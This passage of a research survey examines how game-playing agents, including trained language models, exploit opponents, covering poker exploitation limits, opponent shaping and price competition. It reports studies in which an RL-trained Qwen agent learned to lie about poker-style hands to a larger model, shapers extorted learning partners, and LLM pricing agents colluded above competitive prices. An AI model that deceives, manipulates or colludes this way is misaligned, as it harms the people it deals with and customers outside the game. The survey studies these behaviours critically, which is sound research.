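Ganzfried and Sun, by contrast, object that the method is too pessimistic, because an opponent who departs from the model will seldom switch to the most damaging reply. They show that small errors in the model's probabilities change the payoff only slightly. In rock-paper-scissors, errors of up to 0.01 in each probability change any strategy's payoff by at most 0.03. This result is reassuring about noisy data, but it gives no protection against an opponent who is setting a trap.

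### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that plays a restricted response accepts some possible loss from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that an agent could not exploit opponents and still guarantee itself the full value of the game, but they disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

The agent risks only what it has gained from the opponent's past mistakes. Linus Jeary and Paolo Turrini extend this method in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. They write that for it to work, the opponent's strategy must fail to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such a strategy a gift, because an agent playing that equilibrium strategy earns more than the value of the game.

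Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every gesture earns 0 against uniform play. Even an opponent who always plays rock is playing a best response to uniform play, so a fully safe agent can never exploit that opponent, however obvious the habit.

Gifts do appear if the game has the fourth gesture that loses to the other three. The agent keeps a running balance k, which starts at 0, and updates it after each round:

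k ← k + (the agent's expected payoff against the action it saw) − v

Suppose the agent plays each of rock, paper and scissors a third of the time, and the opponent shows the fourth gesture. The expected payoff is 1, so k rises to 1. The agent may now use any strategy with an exploitability of 1 or less, including always-paper. If it plays paper and the opponent plays scissors, k falls back to 0 and the agent must return to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock instead, k rises to 2.

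The balance uses expected payoffs so that the agent doesn't mistake luck for a gift. If the agent plays uniformly and happens to beat rock with paper, k doesn't change. In poker, the agent sees only part of the opponent's strategy, and under the rule it assumes the rest was as damaging as possible. The version Jeary and Turrini describe also requires the agent to see the opponent's cards after each hand.

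Over T rounds, the agent's expected winnings are at least T × v plus its expected final balance. The agent never risks more than its balance, so the balance never falls below 0 and the expected winnings are at least T × v. McCracken and Bowling's earlier method also kept a running allowance, but it added a small, shrinking amount to it each round, so its guarantee held only as the number of rounds went to infinity.

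Agents can use the balance in different ways. One algorithm plays the most profitable strategy it can in every round without risking more than the current balance. Another waits until the balance is at least as large as the risk of a full best response, and a third exploits only at the end of the match.

### Approximate equilibria and Kuhn poker

All three algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with a lower floor, guaranteeing only that the agent does no worse than the worst result its starting strategy could get.

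They tested this in enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, a game in which each player puts in 1 chip, receives one card and can bet once. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times, using Ganzfried and Sandholm's four types of opponent. The first acts at random. The second acts at random for 100 hands, then plays a perfect counter-strategy for the remaining 900. The third plays close to equilibrium, and the fourth deviates from it slightly.

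The table shows average winnings per hand in the six-card version for the algorithm that uses its balance every round. The crude agent started from a strategy for a three-card game, extended to six cards.

| | Near-exact agent | Crude agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed floor | −0.061 | −0.098 |
| Random opponent, without exploiting | 0.141 | 0.036 |
| Random opponent, exploiting | 0.270 | 0.481 |
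| Random then perfect, without exploiting | −0.041 | −0.085 |
| Random then perfect, exploiting | −0.035 | −0.047 |
| Near-equilibrium opponent, without exploiting | −0.061 | −0.071 |
| Near-equilibrium opponent, exploiting | −0.061 | −0.062 |

(The negative floors are normal, because the player who acts first is at a disadvantage.)

Exploitation helped even against the opponent that turned against the agent after 100 hands. The algorithm that waits until the end of the match to exploit was less successful, and against that opponent it did slightly worse than not exploiting at all.

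The crude agent won far more from the random opponent than the near-exact agent did. Anything above the floor counts as a gift, so a lower floor gives the agent a larger balance and lets it take bigger risks. "Safe" therefore guarantees less as the starting strategy gets worse. A loss of 0.09 a hand would violate Ganzfried and Sandholm's standard but satisfy Jeary and Turrini's.

### StratFormer

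Caen and colleagues trained a neural network, StratFormer, to model and exploit opponents without calculating a limit during play. It plays Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough for exact checks.

At every decision, StratFormer receives 25 numbers. Fifteen of them describe the opponent, as running rates of folding, calling and raising in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy while the network learns to predict the opponent's next action. In the second phase, the network learns from a blend of two targets, the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on equilibrium is

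λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against a perfect opponent the weight is 0.35. It shrinks as opponents get weaker, and reaches zero at an exploitability of 0.40, beyond which the network simply learns the best response.

Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer on 50 opponents they made by distorting the equilibrium strategy. In tests against 12 new ones, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did on the same cards. Most of that gain came from one opponent, a "maniac" that raises constantly, against which StratFormer won 0.821 more than equilibrium play. Without the maniac, the average gain is about 0.04. StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent that calls slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect this is because it kept bluffing an opponent that rarely folds.

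Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 0.050 worse than an equilibrium agent against an equilibrium opponent. This is the wrong test, since always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors would pass it, even though an opponent could win every round by playing scissors. Measuring how much StratFormer can lose requires an opponent trained to beat it, and they did not train one. Their results show that a network can learn to profile and exploit opponents, but not that it does so within limits.

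### Exploits with a certificate

Li and Huang put the limit at the centre of their method, which they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The agent starts from equilibrium play, and at set points in the match it goes through these steps:

1. It groups the opponent's actions by situation, such as holding a king and facing a raise, and compares each action's frequency with its frequency at equilibrium.
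2. It flags a habit only when a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies entirely more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium figure. The intervals allow for repeated checking, and the chance of any false flag in the whole match is at most 5%.
3. It builds a model with the smallest deviation that the data support. If equilibrium play raises 10% of the time and the interval for this opponent runs from 30% to 50%, the model raises 30% of the time.
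4. It solves for a restricted response to that model. Here it borrows from Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), who apply p separately at each decision instead of once for the whole hand.
5. It calculates the exact exploitability of the finished strategy and plays it only if the result is within a budget. Otherwise it tries a lower p.

The final check does not use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the budget. In Leduc hold'em, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while finding the strategy takes more than 6 seconds.

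Li and Huang ran the agent for 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand:

| Method | Gain over equilibrium, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
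| Certified method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The coin flip earned slightly more than the certified method but took nearly 14 times the permitted risk. A fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as the certified method and stayed within the risk limit, though nothing in its design ensured that. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the limit by 65%.

The certificate held up well against opponents that tried to trick the agent. One of them displayed an obvious weakness, waited for the agent to adapt, and then played a perfect counter-strategy. It cost the certified agent 0.009 chips per hand on average. The same agent without a budget lost 1.25. Across three small games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against such opponents and found no expected loss beyond the certified amount, apart from a small allowance for rounding in the solver. (The certificate does not cover bad luck with the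 cards.)

The agent captured only 18% of the available winnings, mostly because it could not confirm enough weaknesses. Confirming that someone raises 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about 1,000 observations of the same kind of situation, and 800 hands provide only dozens of them. Li and Huang consider small errors spread across the whole game typical of people. Among 12 opponents with such errors, a version of the method confirmed a weakness in 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

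The certificate also depends on a game small enough to search completely. In full-size poker, trained attackers would give a developer only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, so the strategy could pass the check and still exceed the limit.

### Whom the limits protect

The limits described so far protect the agent but do not cap its opponent's losses. In Kuhn poker, the random player lost 0.141 a hand to the near-exact agent when the agent did not exploit it, and 0.270 when the agent exploited it "safely". In hold'em, the restricted response that kept the agent's exploitability near 100 won 582 from A60, about six times what equilibrium play won.

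Both methods also adapt to the weakest players and exploit them most, while good players face something close to an equilibrium agent. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, each mistake an opponent makes increases the amount the agent can risk to exploit further mistakes. StratFormer's training removes the pull toward equilibrium for the most exploitable opponents.

To adapt, the agent has to keep a profile of its opponent, and researchers have already built such profiles of people. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that starts exploiting an opponent's preferences once it has enough observations, while keeping its expected payoff above the minimax level with high probability. One application modelled the preferences of human table-tennis players. Anticipating a player's serve is unlikely to hurt them, and a model of someone's habits can also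 be used to help them. But the safety condition concerns only the agent's payoff, so it would be the same if the agent were modelling when a customer gives in on price.

Whether this kind of exploitation is also manipulation depends on the game. Playing paper against someone who favors rock is not manipulation, but exploiting a poker player can be. If a person folds too often, the best response is to bluff them more, so that they give up hands they should have kept. That influences the person through their weakness, against their interests and probably without their knowledge, so it meets the definition of manipulation used here. An equilibrium agent also bluffs, but it doesn't adjust how often it bluffs to suit the opponent.

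The balance rule could also reward an agent for causing mistakes, since each extra mistake benefits the agent when it happens and also loosens the limit. The existing algorithms don't try to cause mistakes, because they treat the opponent's habits as fixed and look for the best reply to them. StratFormer likewise learned from best responses to opponents that never changed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its winnings over a whole match, against opponents who do change, would have a reason to learn to cause mistakes.

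The strict evidence requirement in Li and Huang's method gives people some indirect protection. Someone who plays a few dozen hands would almost always face equilibrium play, because the agent could not confirm anything about them. That protection would shrink if a company kept records of the same customer for years. No one has tested the method on people, so it is unknown how quickly it would find human weaknesses.

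The guarantees also require the game to be zero-sum. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) offers a substitute that applies to repeated games in general. Its agent adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to a punishing strategy when it sees signs of exploitation, so that opponents have no incentive to hold it below a "fair" payoff. This also limits what others can do to the agent. A designer who wants to limit what the agent does to people has to add those people's losses to the agent's objective.

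## The case that the payoffs matter more than the training target

Adding other people's losses to an agent's objective changes the payoffs of the game, however the agent learns to play it. The case for starting with the payoffs comes largely from cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together with one another and with people. Researchers in this field mostly study general-sum games. Most real interactions combine shared and conflicting interests, as when several families fish from the same lake, according to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation adds that companies have a financial reason to want agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, so nobody can assume that every agent will be friendly.

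In these games, an equilibrium can be bad for all the players, or good for them and bad for everyone else, so stable behaviour does not prove safety. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the risk is reaching a bad equilibrium rather than failing to find one. They imagine rival booking agents that reserve tables their users may not need, while the restaurants' own systems overbook in response. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every agent has done its job well.

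Trivedi and colleagues are equally critical of exploitation. The harder an agent exploits patterns in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change their behaviour, and the patterns disappear. But this may not protect people much, because developers can update an AI system in days, while people and institutions take weeks, months or years to adjust.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

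Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, as with the two prisoners who both confess.

Repetition adds other equilibria. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. If the other player cooperates unconditionally, the best response is still to defect every time, for 5 a round instead of 3. But suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent then has three replies worth considering:

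- Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) in total.
- Always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, earns 5/(1 − δ²).

Against the tit-for-tat player, cooperation beats constant defection when δ is above 1/2 and beats alternation when δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns a total of 30, constant defection 14 and alternation about 26. A perfect exploiter would therefore cooperate with the tit-for-tat player, but it would defect against the unconditional cooperator.

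"Trained toward equilibrium" is just as ambiguous here. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, and so are two players who always defect. Neither player in either pair can gain by changing alone, yet the first pair earns 3 each per round and the second earns 1. (If both players know which round is the last, defecting pays in that round, and by working backwards, theory predicts defection throughout.)

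Changing the payoffs removes the ambiguity. If each agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, it gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does, so both kinds of training should produce cooperation. But an agent with this reward also keeps cooperating with a selfish player, who gets 5 a round while the agent's owner gets 0.

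### Self-play that ends in greed

Language models start with cooperative tendencies from human text and later training, so they might avoid the defecting equilibrium. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play, with each player rewarded only for its own payoff. Their learning rule runs a group of complete games from the same starting conditions and reinforces what the agent did in the games where its payoff was higher than in the others.

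They used three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma above, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values. Each agent claims some of every type, and if the claims exceed the supply, the agents share the items in proportion to their claims.

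Trust-and-Split adds conversation. In each round, the agents divide ten coins by the same rule. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, and then both submit their claims. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied about its hand.

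If both agents are honest and the winner takes all the coins, they earn a total of 100, an average of 50 each. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. But claiming all ten is the better choice in any single round. An agent that claims fewer gets fewer than five coins against an agent that claims all ten, and fewer than ten against an agent that claims none. Both agents claiming all ten is therefore an equilibrium of this game, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

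Self-play made every model family greedy in all three games. The Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would in the two splitting games, then collapsed. In Split No-Comm, the agents claimed as much as they could of every item, including items their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins.

### Honest greed and profitable lies

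Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between them kept widening. Sometimes the agent lied about whose hand had won. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a published example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner might be lying. An agent trained against a frozen GPT-5 nano learned to do the same after about 150 steps.

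This is close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. The honest and misleading agents had the same base model, game and learning rule, but the honest ones trained against copies of themselves that were also learning, and the misleading ones against a fixed opponent. Equilibrium-seeking training did better on manipulation.

But the training target may not be the cause. The two opponents differed in size, earlier training and how readily they gave way, as well as in whether they could learn. Training one agent against a frozen early copy of itself would be a fairer test. Late in self-play, the agents also had nothing to gain by lying, because their copies claimed ten coins whatever they were told. The self-play agents may have stayed honest only because they were not rewarded for changing, and Piche and colleagues report no games between those agents and GPT-OSS-120B. They also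 describe the honesty and the lies from transcripts but give no rates for either. The GPT-OSS-120B result comes from three training runs and the GPT-5 nano result from one, and no people took part.

The greedy agents were honest but still harmed cooperative partners. Piche and colleagues paired them with cooperative agents, which were trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The greedy agents averaged 50.6 a round and the cooperative agents 17.5. Cooperative agents averaged 49.9 each when they played one another, so a greedy partner reduced their earnings by almost two-thirds.

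### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues turned to opponent shaping to avoid both greed and gullibility. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses actions for their effect on how the other player learns. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, which calculates how the agent's actions will change the other player's next learning step. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the calculation requires too much computation for large language models.

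Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method that relies on each action's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than the average from that situation. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's action in round t according to its own advantage, A_t. Advantage Alignment instead uses

A_t + βγ × B_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

where B_t is the other player's advantage, γ is a discount that gives older rounds less weight, and β sets the strength of the added term.

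Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. The agent can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the earlier round gave the agent an advantage of 2, the bracket equals 1.8 and the total is −1 + (0.9 × 2 × 1.8) = 2.24, so training reinforces the generous action. With an advantage of −2 instead, the total is −4.24 and training discourages it. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more players that sums the same term over all the other players.

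Piche and colleagues trained Qwen agents this way, with half of the games against earlier versions of the same agent. These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
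| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to greedy agents. They exploited unconditional cooperators, though much less than the greedy agents did. Someone who trusted such an agent completely might do worse than someone who pushed back.

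Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents to earn as much as possible from them. The new agents could not exploit them and learned to cooperate, as the tit-for-tat calculation predicts. Exploitation-seeking training had produced misleading agents against GPT-OSS-120B, but with the same payoffs and learning rule, it produced cooperative ones when the only change was to an opponent that retaliates.

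The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which a company would seldom have when that player is a customer. The evidence that the method is robust comes from matches against greedy and learning opponents, and there is no worst-case guarantee.

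### Shaping for profit and for mutual benefit

A shaper with selfish payoffs can be far worse for its partner than an ordinary greedy agent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, both built on a small Gemma model. The learner updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100 rounds, so its reward included the effects of its play on the learner's updates.

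In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each per round. When a shaper played against an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, much less than the learner would get from mutual defection. The shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation early in training, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the rest. The same method worked in matching pennies, where two ordinary learners roughly broke even. The shaper won 0.99 a round, although a player using an equilibrium strategy would have lost nothing on average.

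Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation, but kept the learner's payoffs and the shaper's training method the same. The learner earned 2.86 a round, up from 0.10. This is the clearest evidence that payoffs can matter more than the training target, although it comes from a 2-billion-parameter model that could choose between only two actions.

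The new payoffs still need careful design. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and the other player defected at the new equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Adding the shaper to this game raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96 without new payoffs.

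Agents with purely selfish payoffs can also end up cooperating, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Their agents spent half of their training games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody told them which they were facing. Weis and colleagues took the process apart to see why cooperation appeared:

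1. Training against varied strategies taught an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, meaning that it made cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the rewards.
3. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's pressure pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

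Mutual vulnerability to extortion therefore produced the cooperation. When the agents trained only against another learner, or when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing, they fell back into mutual defection. The payoffs were the same in every case, so they don't determine the result alone. It's also unclear whether the mechanism would protect people, because a person who adapts to an agent but can't put comparable pressure on it is in the same position as the frozen agent in the second step.

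### When cooperation means a cartel

Cooperation between agents can also hurt people outside the game. Two sellers who set prices face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each can gain by undercutting the other, but their customers benefit from mutual defection. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied sellers that were simple reinforcement learners and could not communicate. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they kept prices high by punishing a price cut for a while before gradually returning to cooperation.

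Punishment of this kind can be part of an equilibrium. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that sellers can sustain such collusion if they care enough about future profits. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) builds this condition into its model of AI sellers. In some markets, equilibrium requires high prices. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) analyses two sellers who each choose a rule for responding to the other's price and can revise it only occasionally. With two possible prices and standard assumptions about profits, every equilibrium leads to the monopoly price. With more prices, both sellers always expect to earn more than they would under competition. In this market, a training method that perfectly achieved equilibrium would therefore produce a seller that colludes.

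Customers fare better in other markets. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller takes every sale. Most pairs ended close to the competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 did so within ten million rounds. When UCB played itself, prices stayed near the ceiling.

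Bichler and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the kind of regret a learner minimises. Ordinary regret measures how much better the learner would have done by using one fixed price throughout. Swap regret measures how much better it would have done by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If both sellers eliminate swap regret, neither can earn more than the margin of a single price step. If they eliminate only ordinary regret, prices can stay well above that level. The training target therefore matters to customers here, even with the payoffs held fixed.

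Language models complicate both explanations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and let them set prices for 300 rounds. The agents had no training in the game and no instruction to collude, yet they raised prices above the competitive level. Agents whose prompt stressed profit earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume. When Fish and colleagues inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, the agent raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. They found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

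Bichler and colleagues found that the interface also affects pricing. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high against agents of the same type, while agents that worked from summaries and chose price probabilities for many rounds at a time moved toward competition. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a simulation posted on the forum LessWrong, sellers used an optional chat channel to agree on price floors, although no prompt told them to.

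Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, covers a 2020 analysis of German petrol stations. The researchers inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with competitors but did not rise at local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 28% when both adopted the software and did not rise when only one did.

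An agent trained to find mutual benefit would presumably learn to keep prices high as well. Advantage Alignment includes the other player's advantage in its training signal, but the formula has no term for customers who are not players.

### Penalties for exploitability, collusion and external costs

Arumugam and colleagues build their three penalties into a method called SEPO, which trains a language model to maximise

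u − λ_e × e − λ_c × c − λ_x × x

where u is the agent's own payoff, e is how much a pool of hostile opponents gains from it, c is how often it joins in harmful coordination with a collusive partner, and x is the cost to others. The weights λ vary by game. In the prisoner's dilemma they are 2.4, 1.0 and 1.8. In Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum, only exploitability has a weight.

Small Gemma and Qwen models were trained with SEPO after supervised training on examples of expert play. In a negotiation over several types of item, supervised training alone raised Gemma's exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03 because the model learned to give too much away. SEPO then lowered it to 0.14 and raised the model's payoff to 10.93, compared with 6.04 before any training. In Kuhn poker, both models reached zero exploitability against the hostile pool at some point in training, but Qwen's later rose to 0.85, worse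 than its starting value.

These results are weak evidence that the penalties make agents safer. The "safety" score that Arumugam and colleagues report is the training objective, so a higher score shows that training improved what it was optimizing. The score also includes the agent's own payoff. In the negotiation, Gemma's safety score rose from −0.32 to 2.19, while its exploitability ended slightly higher than before training.

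The SEPO experiments also have only two baselines, the original models and supervised training. They include no version trained on payoff alone, so nobody can tell whether the penalties helped or whether any reinforcement learning would have done as well.

The printed algorithm makes this gap more serious. SEPO's learning rule compares each practice game with the average of its group. If every game in the group carries the same penalty P, a game with payoff u is scored as (u − P) − (average u − P), and the penalty cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues are aware of the problem and write that they compute the exploitability penalty separately for each game, but their printed algorithm computes one penalty for the whole group. If the code does the same, SEPO was training on payoff alone.

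The paper's figures for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma also conflict. The text reports exploitability of 0.625 at every stage and only negative safety scores, but the table gives exploitability of 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703 and only positive safety scores. SEPO is useful mainly as a list of what a designer might want to penalise.

### Questions on which the three views part

People who favour equilibrium training, bounded exploitation or better payoffs disagree partly about what "safe" should mean, but they also expect different answers to several factual questions:

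- Does training against a fixed opponent produce more deception than self-play when the base model, the game and the opponent's initial behaviour are the same? The equilibrium case needs the answer to be yes. If payoffs dominate, both agents should deceive wherever deception pays.
- How much deception remains at equilibrium? Bluffing is part of good poker, so an agent could be impossible to exploit and still mislead people.
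- Do agents trained toward an equilibrium get close to one, and which do they reach when there are several? The minimax guarantee is of little use to an agent that stops far short, and stability is of little use to people stuck in a bad equilibrium.
- Can people predict a fixed strategy better than one that adapts to them, and do they work with it better? Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, offers some evidence.
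- Do limits on an agent's possible losses also reduce what people lose? Supporters of bounded exploitation need this to be true if their limits are to count as protection for anyone but the agent's owner.
- Will an agent trained against models of people learn to cause mistakes, or only to profit from those people already make?
- Do selfish habits learned in games spread to other tasks? If they do, giving an agent harmless payoffs after training may come too late.
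- Which changes an agent's treatment of people more, new payoffs with the same training method or a new training method with the same payoffs? Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the payoffs and saw a large effect, but their learner was another program.

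## Whether an unexploitable agent still deceives

Some deception remains at equilibrium, and Kuhn poker is small enough to show exactly how much and why. The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised the game and worked out all the optimal strategies for both players in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950).

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in 1 chip and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets 1 more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the chip already in. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and the first player calls or folds in response to a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The jack always loses in that case, so betting with it is a bluff.

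These are the equilibrium strategies:

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α, otherwise checks. Folds to a bet. | After a check, bets with probability 1/3. Folds to a bet. |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. | After a check, checks. Calls a bet with probability 1/3. |
| King | Bets with probability 3α, otherwise checks and calls. | Always bets or calls. |

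The first player can choose any α from 0 to 1/3 and loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in every case.

Suppose the first player holds the jack. Checking loses 1 chip, whether the hand ends in a showdown or a fold. If the first player bets, the second player is equally likely to hold the king, which always calls, or the queen, which calls with probability q. The average result of betting is

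½ × (−2) + ½ × [q × (−2) + (1 − q) × 1] = −½ − 3q/2

| How often the opponent calls with the queen | Betting the jack | Checking the jack | What an exploiter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.5 | −1 | Always bluffs |
| One time in three | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Always | −2 | −1 | Never bluffs |

At equilibrium the opponent calls one time in three, so bluffing does as well as not bluffing. The players still need to control how often they bluff, because the other side could exploit the wrong frequency. Suppose the first player has checked with the queen and now faces a bet, and the second player always bets the king and bets the jack with probability b. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 from a jack and loses 2 to a king, for an average of 2(b − 1)/(1 + b), which matches the −1 from folding when b is 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player does better by folding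 every queen, and if the second player bluffs more often, the first player does better by always calling.

A second player who never bluffs but otherwise follows the equilibrium can be exploited. The best opponent folds the queen to every bet and bets every king, and so wins 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The second player's exploitability is therefore 1/9 of a chip per hand.

The first player can avoid bluffing without lowering its guaranteed average payoff by setting α to 0. But that player then also checks every king, hiding a strong card, which Kuhn calls underbidding. Exploitability is zero for every α in the range, so measuring exploitability cannot help a developer pick the strategy that bluffs least.

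Whether a player should bluff also depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is 2 chips instead of 1, bluffing with the jack wins 1 chip when the opponent folds a queen and loses 3 when the opponent holds the king. The average is −1, the same as checking. Kuhn shows that this version has an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. With a bet above 2 chips, bluffing would do worse than checking even against someone who always folded the queen.

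Language models don't automatically bluff at equilibrium rates. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested several models on Kuhn poker in different languages. A Gemma model bluffed on at most 2.4% of its opportunities, far below the one in three that equilibrium requires of the second player. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can give a plausible reason for its play in a single hand while missing the frequencies that make the whole strategy hard to exploit. So a language model that bluffs may not be following any fixed rate.

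### General and targeted deception

An equilibrium agent practises general deception, bluffing equally often against everyone, while an exploiter practises targeted deception, fitting its bluffs to one player's weakness. When the exploiter moves first with a jack, it always bluffs against a player who never calls with the queen, and never against one who always calls. Each bluff against the timid player gains it half a chip on average compared with checking. An equilibrium agent with α at 1/3 bluffs with only a third of its jacks, so it gains an average of a sixth of a chip per jack against the same player.

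An exploitative agent can get most of its winnings by targeting its current opponent's flaws. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a Kuhn poker agent against past versions of itself and a set of flawed scripted players, and let it read the earlier hands of each match. It won 0.38 big blinds per hand from the flawed players, but the same agent won 0.09 when it couldn't see the earlier hands. A version trained only in a self-play league won about 0.03. The researchers did not report how often any of these agents bluffed.

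In poker, the difference between general and targeted bluffs is close to the difference between a permitted feint and manipulation. A general bluff works even on experts, because one player can't see the other's card. Even a perfect second player holding the queen folds to two-thirds of bluffs. A targeted bluff depends on a particular person's error, as the definition of manipulation requires.

An equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee even when the opponent has read it in full, but a plan to bluff a timid player every time stops working once that player hears about it. Targeted deception therefore works only if the person doesn't know how the agent plays, while general deception requires only that they don't know the hidden card.

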